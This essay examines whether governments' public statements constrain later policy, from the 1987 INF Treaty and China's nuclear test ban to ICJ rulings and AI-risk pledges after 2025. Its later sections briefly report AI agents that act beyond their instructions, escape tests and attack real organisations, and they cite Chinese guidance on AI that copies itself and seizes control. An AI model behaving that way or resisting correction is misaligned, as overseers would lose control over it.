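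The sceptics' prediction held at first. Soviet negotiators rejected the zero option and walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. An American participant told the broadcaster WGBH that the first hint of Soviet acceptance came at Reykjavik. That summit failed because Mikhail Gorbachev tied missile cuts to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. On 28 February 1987 he dropped this link and said he was ready to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles in Europe "without delay", as *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty* (2009) recounts.

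ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) describes the obstacles that remained. Washington wanted the SS-20s in Asia gone too, while Moscow worried about older Pershing I missiles in West Germany. Gorbachev gave up the Asian missiles in July, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap the German ones. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* quotes Reagan as saying at the ceremony that the treaty "didn't simply codify the status quo".

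Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was arguably trapped, whereas Reagan got what he had requested. She wrote in her memoirs, *The Downing Street Years* (1993), that she had always disliked the zero option and had gone along with it in the hope that the Soviets would never accept. Richard Nixon, Henry Kissinger and NATO's American commander, General Bernard Rogers, all warned in 1987 that the deal would weaken Europe's defences. But NATO governments had publicly endorsed zero for more than five years, and none blocked the deal. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

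Thatcher's account is some of the most direct evidence of rhetorical entrapment in arms control, because she described both her tactical motive and her disappointment. But it is a politician's recollection, and she may have given way mainly because she valued her friendship with Reagan.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. According to a former Gorbachev spokesman cited by the National Security Archive, the plan's drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse and saw the proposal as good propaganda, much as some Americans had seen the zero option. The chief of the Soviet general staff could accept the plan even if the Americans agreed to it, because he reasoned that Moscow would still have its advantage in conventional forces.

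### What differed between 1955 and 1987

The inequality set out earlier needs only a small addition to cover offers that a government makes for show. Let *g* be what the government gains in propaganda from the offer, and *q* the chance that its rival accepts. If the rival accepts, the government can either comply, which costs *k*, or back out, which costs *p*(1 − *r*)*h*. It will choose whichever is cheaper. The offer is therefore worth making when

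**g > q × min(k, p(1 − r)h)**

Suppose a government gains 5 units of propaganda value from making an offer. If the other side accepts, it would lose 40 by complying or 30 by backing out. If officials see a 10 percent chance of acceptance, the expected loss from backing out is 3, so they make the offer. If the true chance is 50 percent, the expected loss is 15 and the offer is a mistake. Hard-liners who were certain the Soviets would refuse could therefore propose something they would have hated to deliver.

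Backing out in 1955 did little political damage, partly because few voters were watching. By contrast, NATO had chosen to put its new missiles in countries where hundreds of thousands marched against them. Allied governments had defended the deployments by saying they would gladly accept zero instead. If Washington had refused zero in 1987, Kohl would have had to explain to West Germans why the missiles were staying.

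The zero option was also simple enough that anyone could see whether Moscow had accepted it, once the Asian missiles were included. The 1955 package had stages, ceilings and several kinds of inspector, so Macmillan could welcome half of it and say that the missing half was essential.

Gorbachev removed inspection as an excuse by accepting it. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that the treaty's verification measures were new and that Soviet negotiators made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections. American officials had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost any suspect site. When Moscow proved willing, they asked for less in August 1987, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. This repeated the events of 1955 on a smaller scale, although this time the negotiations succeeded. A complete ban on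 the missiles made the retreat easier to defend, since inspectors no longer had to count how many each side had left.

The most important difference was probably that Reagan wanted the deal, whereas Eisenhower's officials relied on nuclear weapons to offset the large Soviet army and did not want to ban them. American deployments had also given Moscow something to gain from a deal, so Gorbachev was not simply calling a bluff. Because there are only two cases and all of these conditions changed together, nobody can say how much each one contributed. The 1987 record suggests that an earlier public offer can help a leader who wants an agreement overcome reluctant colleagues and allies, but it does not show that the offer would have forced Reagan to sign had he opposed the treaty.

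The treaty lasted 32 years. The United States left it in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that it banned.

Gorbachev could accept the zero option because it was a specific offer. Xi's remark that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control proposes no exchange, so American diplomats could agree with it without committing Beijing to anything. To hold Beijing to the remark, they would have to turn it into a proposal of their own, such as mutual observation of shutdown tests, and see whether Chinese officials could refuse it without looking evasive.

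### China and the nuclear test ban

Pressure on China's image has worked at least once, leading it to give up nuclear testing, which its armed forces valued. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing, but China continued with one or two tests a year during the talks, according to *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013). China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September.

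China had made public commitments that others could quote. In October 1993, just after a nuclear test that drew wide criticism, it said it would work for a test ban treaty no later than 1996. At a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1995, it joined the other members in promising to complete the test ban treaty by that date. It tested another weapon three days after the conference ended, so the promise set a deadline for the testing programme but did not stop it at once.

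Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, makes the main case in *Social States* (2008) that image mattered in China's decision to join the nuclear test ban. He argues that the ban was a real sacrifice for China's security. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China had less data for designing or checking warheads by computer. Nobody threatened serious sanctions if it stayed out or offered a large reward for joining. Yet Chinese officials and arms control specialists told him that China could not stand against a worldwide trend, and that refusing would hurt its reputation as a responsible major power.

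Under what Johnston calls "social influence", a government seeks praise and avoids shame from a group whose approval it values, without necessarily changing its mind about the policy. He thinks the pressure grows with the size of the audience and how much the government identifies with it. China presented itself as a champion of developing countries, and most of them wanted the ban.

The bargaining record fits this fairly well. China first asked for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those used in excavation. By June 1996 it was almost alone, and it settled for a clause that lets members reconsider the question ten years after the treaty takes effect. It held out longer on inspections, where it had more support, and in August it won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*,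 from CISAC, Stanford University's arms control centre, gives similar reasons for the decision to suspend testing. Beijing wanted to increase confidence that it would sign and to show that it was adapting to "the world trend".

Officials who give up a weapon have reasons to describe the decision as responsible, so their explanations need checking against what they gave up. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion article in The Japan Times, suggested that China gave up less by signing the test ban treaty than Johnston believes. Its author assumed that Beijing had signed because it expected a technical breakthrough that would make testing unnecessary. He cited a report that the American defence secretary had offered China computer simulation technology in 1994 in return for its signature. He offered no proof that China received any, but the timing supports part of his argument, because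 China signed only after completing a series of tests that may have given its designers most of what they needed.

Chinese leaders may also have expected the treaty never to take effect. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, all 44 listed countries with nuclear capabilities must ratify it first, and India had announced before China signed that it would not join. But if Chinese leaders thought the treaty was worthless, they could have signed it and kept testing until it took effect, and they instead stopped testing nearly two months before signing.

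A third possibility is that China kept the option of very small tests. According to The National Interest's *Nuclear Test Ban*, American officials have said that China and Russia may not be observing the ban fully, and small explosions are easy to muffle underground. Such tests could help maintain a design but would be a poor substitute for the larger ones China gave up.

Together, these explanations reduce *k* but don't eliminate it, because even a country that had finished its current warheads gave up a reliable way to develop the next ones by signing. Johnston's argument therefore persuasively explains why China accepted the ban in 1996 rather than several years later, but it is weaker as proof that image alone could have stopped a programme its generals considered unfinished.

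The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and the Trump administration announced in February 2018 that it would not seek approval, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the United States. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China had still not ratified the treaty that month, according to RNA Media's *1996 Moratorium* (2025).

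SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* reports that Chinese delegates have described China's preparations to ratify the test-ban treaty as "serious and orderly". China has also helped build 11 monitoring stations on its territory. Yet its legislature, which normally approves whatever security laws it receives, has never approved the treaty, perhaps because China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. American inaction gives Chinese leaders an excuse that few governments would dispute, and they lose nothing by using it while both countries refrain from testing.

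A government can easily drop a promise of restraint that no treaty backs, as France did with nuclear testing. France announced a pause in 1992, but a new president, Jacques Chirac, ended it in 1995, and the country conducted six more tests despite protests around the world. The protests may have shortened the series, since Chirac had planned up to eight tests. He then ended testing for good and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests.

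China's behaviour over the nuclear test ban gives some hope that it can be held to its words on AI. But developing countries wanted nuclear tests to stop, whereas many of them want access to AI, as the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building suggests. They therefore have less reason to shame China over the risk of losing control of AI.

### When a statement binds in law

A government's words can create a legal duty even without a treaty. The leading case also concerns French nuclear tests. France had been exploding nuclear devices in the atmosphere above the South Pacific since 1966, and in May 1973 New Zealand and Australia sued it at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between governments. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on New Zealand while the case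 continued, but France carried out two more series.

French officials meanwhile began to say that these tests would soon end. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be ready to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later the French embassy in Wellington wrote that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last. New Zealand saw the quoted phrase as an escape clause. On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference he had made clear that this round would be the last. In October his defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out the embassy's qualifying phrase, he confirmed that he had.

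In *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that France had bound itself. The court explained that a public declaration creates a legal obligation if the government makes it "with an intent to be bound". Other governments need not accept it or give anything in return. The declaration can take any form, including a spoken answer to a journalist. But judges should read a statement narrowly when it would limit a government's freedom of action.

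Intent to be bound is different from sincerity. The judges inferred Giscard's intent from his words, his authority as head of state, and the circumstances, including a pending lawsuit about the tests he was discussing. They did not try to discover his private plans, so he would have been equally bound if he had secretly hoped to resume testing. They reasoned that France had to assume other governments might rely on what it said.

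On 1 November New Zealand's prime minister said that nothing from the French government amounted to an assurance. Seven weeks later the Court found that France had given one, and it dismissed New Zealand's claim because there was nothing left to decide.

France never tested in the atmosphere again, but this is weak evidence that the ruling constrained it, because France had already announced that it could continue testing underground. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges refused by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

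Alfred Rubin, of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, predicted that officials would consult the Court's rule whenever they considered declaring a future policy. If he was right, governments may have learned from the ruling mainly to choose words that do not bind them.

Chile's diplomats had been choosing such words for decades. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879 and has wanted it back ever since. In 2013 Bolivia asked the Court to rule that Chile must negotiate to give it "sovereign access" to the Pacific, citing almost a century of encouraging remarks. In 1919 Chile said it was "willing to seek" an outlet for Bolivia. In 1951 its president said he was willing to "give an ear to" any Bolivian proposal. In 1975 General Pinochet spoke of an "unchanging purpose of studying" the problem with Bolivia, and in 1979 a Chilean representative said his country had always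 been willing to negotiate.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) rejected Bolivia's claim by twelve votes to three. The judges found that Chile had expressed willingness to negotiate without undertaking a duty to do so. They rejected several other arguments that a critic of broken promises might find attractive:

- **Reliance.** A government can sometimes hold another to a clear statement if it relied on that statement and suffered for it, a rule that lawyers call estoppel. Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position to its own disadvantage because of what Chile said.
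- **Expectations.** Bolivia said that Chile had raised hopes which it could not fairly disappoint. The judges found no general rule of international law that protects such hopes.
- **Resolutions.** The Organization of American States had adopted 11 resolutions on the subject, and Chile had let a few pass without objection. The resolutions were only recommendations, and Chile's consent to them did not make them binding.
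- **Repetition.** Bolivia argued that all these statements together had created a duty even if none did so alone. The judges answered that adding them up changed nothing.

One of the dissenting judges, Patrick Robinson, thought that some of the exchanges went beyond that willingness and created an obligation. The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* treats two joint declarations from the 1970s as treaties. Judges can therefore disagree about whether a statement is a promise or a diplomatic courtesy, but Bolivia's evidence was far more extensive than anything governments have yet said about AI, and it persuaded only three of fifteen judges.

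### The Bletchley Declaration under the same test

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 meets the easiest requirement, since governments issued it publicly, but its wording falls short. The signatories "resolve" to intensify and sustain their cooperation, which is similar to Pinochet's statement that he had an unchanging purpose of studying a problem. They also aim to act on AI risks "as appropriate", which leaves each government even more discretion than "in the normal course of events" left France. France lost its qualification because its president and defence minister later spoke without it, whereas nobody has removed the one in the Bletchley text.

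The circumstances also suggest that the governments at Bletchley did not bind themselves. France was responding to a demand for one specific assurance, and it was clear what would break it. The governments at Bletchley were describing a shared concern at a conference, with no dispute before them. A court that reads limits on a government's freedom narrowly would almost certainly find no duty to restrict any AI system. Repeating similar language at later summits would not create one, since Bolivia lost when it argued that repeated statements added up to an obligation.

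A binding version might be an announcement by Xi that from 1 January 2028 China will not permit the release of any model that has failed a named shutdown test. If he said this publicly and without conditions, other governments could argue that China had bound itself, even if he spoke only to impress them. Their case would be stronger if the United States had delayed one of its own models because it relied on his announcement.

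A government that wanted to hold another to its words in court would need a court that could hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

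## What happened when AI risk statements became inconvenient

Courts are unlikely to enforce a government's statement on AI risk, so any penalty for dropping one has to come from voters, legislators or other governments. The United States and Britain began dropping theirs in early 2025, about fifteen months after they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. These reversals are evidence of whether earlier statements constrained later policy, but not of whether earlier officials were sincere. Joe Biden's advisers could have believed everything they wrote in an order that Donald Trump later cancelled.

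### The end of Biden's order

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed his main executive order on AI, saying that "we need to govern this technology". It required companies to notify the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model on the market had used. They also had to share the results of their safety tests.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed his own order, making it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that obstructed that policy.

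Democrats and civil rights groups complained that Trump had removed protections without replacing them. They could not accuse him of breaking his word, because his party had called Biden's order "dangerous" in its platform and promised to repeal it. Nobody could sue to save the reporting duty either, because the order included the usual statement that it created no rights enforceable in court.

Congress did not restore the duty. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models for government evaluation, but it did not pass. No one could trace any electoral penalty to the revocation. The Georgia utility commissioners who were voted out that November lost over electricity bills.

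In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump opposed such state laws, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them. California would probably have legislated even if Trump had not revoked Biden's order. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill in August 2024, while the order was still in force, but Newsom vetoed it.

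### The refusals in Paris

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that Britain had used at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." About sixty countries, including China, endorsed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

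British officials said they agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on AI. This comes closer to a charge of hypocrisy than anything Trump's critics said about the revoked order, because Dudfield contrasted Britain's refusal with the reputation it had built at Bletchley.

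But refusing to sign did not break a promise. The Paris declaration was mostly about access to AI, sustainability and work, and barely covered losing control of AI systems. A government that took Bletchley seriously could have refused to sign because the text was too weak, and Britain's stated reason was close to that. Vance did not need such an excuse, because he wanted his audience to see a change of direction.

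Other governments did not shut out Britain or the United States. Both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain may have hoped that siding with the United States in Paris would win American goodwill, since a Labour member of Parliament told the BBC that the country had little choice but to follow the United States. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement that included joint work on AI. Any goodwill Britain gained was limited, since Washington suspended the agreement three months later over a trade dispute.

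### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the institute, which tests advanced models for the government, would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected to dropping bias from the institute's work. The AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied in effect that little had changed, because security had been its focus from the start.

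In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Yet he kept its voluntary agreements with developers and told it to go on testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

Neither new name shows that a government had stopped working on loss of control. Britain's institute began a fund for alignment research in July 2025, after "safety" had been dropped from its name. In November 2026 it briefed the prime minister on the risk that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

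Allied governments adapted to the change. In December 2025 the members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States had launched in November 2024, dropped "safety" from its name too. In Britain, the old name has almost vanished. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a critical report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the "AI Security Institute" was founded in 2023, when it had a different name.

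### Britain's promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year. By mid-2025 ministers were talking about a broader bill that was at least another year away.

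Britain is a better test than the United States of whether government statements constrain later policy, because the party that made the promise is still in power. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by September 2026, could attribute the promise to Starmer but could hardly blame another party for it.

His critics have pressed him repeatedly. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

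At Labour's conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer she quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Narayan's answer also did not address models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

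Narayan (2026) sounded more worried a few days later in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October. He warned of serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions", and wrote that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks. He proposed to handle the risks partly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and covers the protection of services such as energy and water.

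The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, with detailed rules and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a hostile comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. The law could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

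If Smith has read the clause correctly, Britain is close to using a cyber security measure to take some of the powers it promised in 2024. But in November the Labour-majority Commons committee found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including no statutory right to examine models, no duty to report incidents, and no power to stop a release. The AI Security Institute sees new models before release only because companies let it.

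On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His office's list of measures included new money, a cabinet committee and the still unpassed cyber bill, but no law on frontier AI. The next day a journalist responded that "Principles are not laws" (Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*).

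The government soon offered another excuse. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that a British AI law was "not something any one country could pass", and that it might cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's claim two months earlier that British law alone already prevented superintelligence. It also conflicts with the example of South Korea, which passed an AI law that includes safety duties for the largest models and took effect in January 2026.

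The worry about access is better supported. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. But Britain has no frontier AI law, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. These figures suggest that a British law would reduce access, but only modestly, unless developers reacted to it much more strongly than they have to the EU's.

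### Trump at the UN and in Shenzhen

In 2024 American diplomats persuaded the UN General Assembly that the world should govern AI. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He mocked people who had warned about climate change and were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Earlier that month he had called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

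Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that Trump still promised some oversight, saying the United States would watch AI closely through the Justice Department and lead "safely and responsibly". He also announced that American documents would from now on call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*), but the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence".

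Several other leaders disagreed with Trump. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that "humans can and should be in the driver's seat", and Burnham asked for a single set of global principles. Before the Assembly, more than 20 leaders, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China supported. But neither Borenstein nor Xinhua reports anyone quoting the 2024 American resolution to Trump. Under the theory of rhetorical entrapment, someone has to argue that the United States was contradicting itself, whereas the other leaders argued that Trump was wrong.

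Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments must manage very carefully. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports, he then said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters because "robust" would also cover strict American rules, while "globalist" would only repeat what he had said at the UN.

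On the same occasion, Xi Jinping again asked for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This was an easy way to look responsible beside Trump. It may have lowered the United States' standing somewhat with the other governments there, but none is known to have changed its policy as a result.

Trump's words against regulation did not bind his own government either. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain a licence before supplying advanced American chips to customers there, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The rule was meant to keep computing power from China. Officials could say they were controlling exports rather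 than regulating AI, the same kind of excuse governments use when they drop a promise to regulate.

### Why some reversals are harder to punish

Trump openly repudiated his predecessor's policy. Governments can also let a promise lapse quietly, rename it, or redefine the danger as a matter of national security. Open repudiation gives up any claim to be keeping the earlier promise, so in the inequality *r*, the share of blame that an excuse removes, should be close to zero. Trump escaped mainly because the people whose approval he wanted agreed with him, which made *h* small. A leader whose supporters cared about AI safety could not have repudiated the policy so openly and would have needed an excuse.

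Silence works best when a promise has no date. Suppose Britain's government would lose 8 units of whatever it values by passing the promised law. If it doesn't pass the law, there is an 80 percent chance that critics will confront it, and it would then lose 40 units if it had no excuse. If ministers can remove 90 percent of the blame by saying the bill is still coming, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2, and they do nothing. Had the manifesto promised a bill by the end of 2025, the same answer might remove only 30 percent of the blame in late 2026. The expected loss would then be 22.4, and they would legislate. The numbers are invented, but they show why Kyle's remark about a bill within a year, which set a date, helped his critics more than anything else he said.

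**Renaming** an institute leaves a government with the excuse that the work goes on as before. To bring *r* down, critics have to find work that has stopped. In Britain they could point to work on bias, which Kyle had openly dropped, but not to research on controlling AI. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an institute was quietly doing less of that research, especially if its agreements with companies were confidential.

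**Redefinition** raises *r* by giving the government something else to show. Burnham can point to a cyber bill and £500 million for testing and defences, and an audience may well accept these as what he promised. The American respondents reacted similarly when they mostly approved of a fifth of a promised emissions cut. Officials can also cite security as a reason to keep details secret, which lowers *p*, the chance that anyone confronts them.

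But redefining AI risk as a security problem can keep much of the original promise. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and into someone else's computers is both a failure of control and a cyber attack, and a clause that lets inspectors examine such an agent addresses both. Critics who treat every mention of security as a retreat may therefore overlook that they got part of what they asked for. The clause would do less about a model that resists correction without attacking anything.

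### Whether the reversals were free

As far as the public record shows, nobody lost office, lost a lawsuit or lost a place in later talks because of these reversals. Roytburg reported that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in the same week that Trump attacked global control at the UN. The reversals may still have hurt the governments that made them, because some damage would take years to appear and some would be hard to see.

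Partners who watched Washington abandon one set of commitments may ask for more before they accept the next, such as inspections or a treaty instead of a joint statement. Negotiators for a later president who broke no commitments might have to face those demands.

| Possible cost | What would show it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners trust American promises less | Negotiators cite the reversals of 2025 when they ask for inspections or a treaty | None made public |
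| Partners organise without Washington | They agree rules that the United States opposes | More than 20 leaders asked for binding measures, but have not agreed any |
| Britain loses influence over AI rules | Governments cite its missing law when they resist the Manchester Compact | Too early, since Britain's presidency starts in 2027 |
| Voters punish the reversal | Candidates lose support over the broken promise itself | None clearly tied to a promise |

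The call by the 20 leaders is the closest thing to evidence of a political penalty, but it is weak evidence. It followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real organisations. Those incidents would have alarmed European governments whatever Washington had said in 2023.

The reversals since 2025 may also understate the penalty for abandoning a promise in general. If governments avoid making statements they expect to regret, the promises they make and then break would mostly be those that carry little penalty for breaking. Researchers on audience costs face the same problem.

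This could explain why governments refuse to sign. If signing had no consequences, Britain and the United States had little reason to refuse in Paris, unless refusing itself helped them. It may have, since Vance pleased his supporters by refusing publicly, and Britain may have wanted to please Vance. China's conduct is more informative. Beijing readily signs declarations and often talks about human control, yet it did not join the call for binding measures. Like the governments that ratified the Torture Convention without accepting its complaints article, it seems to single out the commitments that could be used against it. That is evidence that China takes binding rules seriously, but weaker evidence that it fears being quoted.

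Labour's retreat between its manifesto and the King's Speech is better evidence on that point, because neither text was legally binding. Within about a month, Labour weakened its promise of "binding regulation" to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", before it had a bill to defend. Most likely, ministers had not settled what they wanted and did not want Parliament to hold them to more. The drafters would not have needed to weaken the wording if they thought it had no consequences.

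The argument that promises constrain governments in unseen ways becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters say every broken promise committed the government to little and every missing promise shows that it feared being held to one. They need internal government documents, such as a draft in which an official struck out a sentence and warned that critics would quote it. No such document about AI has become public, and historians may have to wait as long for one as they did for the 1955 disarmament memorandum.

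Britain's G20 presidency could produce evidence sooner. Burnham wants other governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, but a British parliamentary committee has reported that the country's own experts have no legal right to do so. Any government that dislikes the Manchester Compact can quote that report to him. If he then introduces the law that Reynolds ruled out, and officials say they needed it to be credible abroad, ignoring the 2024 promise will have had consequences for the government.

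## Whether any AI risk statement has since constrained policy

While Britain and the United States were dropping some of what they had said about AI risk, governments also took steps that matched their statements. The United States put human control of nuclear launches into law. Chinese standards officials wrote loss of control into official guidance, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Earlier statements may have constrained policy in each case, but the governments might have done the same without them, because they feared the technology, wanted a successful summit, or gave up nothing by acting.

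### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments said the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner, a phrase China had used in its Global AI Governance Initiative a year earlier.

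The United States had already promised this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar promises, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to join them. In Lima, the United States only repeated its own policy, but American diplomats got China to say something new. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul.

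Five weeks after the agreement with Xi, Biden signed the annual defence act, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The agreement may not have led to this provision, since members of both parties had already proposed a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons in April 2023, and the act does not mention the agreement. Congress attached no penalty to the provision, but a later president would need Congress to repeal it, whereas Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI without Congress.

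The Lima pledge did not lead either government to make wider commitments. In late 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. In February 2026 both countries declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain. Neither action broke the pledge, since a government can keep people in charge of launches without supporting a particular resolution or declaration.

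Nobody is known to have accused either government of breaking the pledge, and it is hard to see how an outsider could. If a program reported incoming American missiles, recommended a strike and gave a Chinese commander four minutes to approve it, Beijing could truthfully say that a human had made the decision. Nuclear command systems are also among a state's best-kept secrets, so *p* in the earlier inequality, the chance that someone confronts the government, is close to zero.

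The idea came back in a broader form in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said in one description that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone that picks a single target, but the second probably would not. A week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

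*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Xinhua report that serves as Beijing's account of the meeting, records Xi's usual call for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions. Either government can quote the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons to the other, because both published it. If an American diplomat quoted the 2026 version to Beijing, Chinese officials could answer that those were Bessent's words.

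Trump had thrown out most of Biden's AI policy and could have dropped the Lima pledge too, but his government extended it. The extension is the best example so far of an American statement on AI risk surviving a change of president. It is weak evidence that the pledge constrained policy, because the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, and generals in both countries have their own reasons for wanting to decide when a war starts. Nothing in Bessent's remarks suggests that anyone had to remind Trump of Biden's commitment.

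### Loss of control in Chinese guidance

In September 2024 a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks with recommended responses. The more distant risks it listed include AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended ways to halt a system in an emergency. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, two months after Xi spoke in Shanghai about preventing loss of control.

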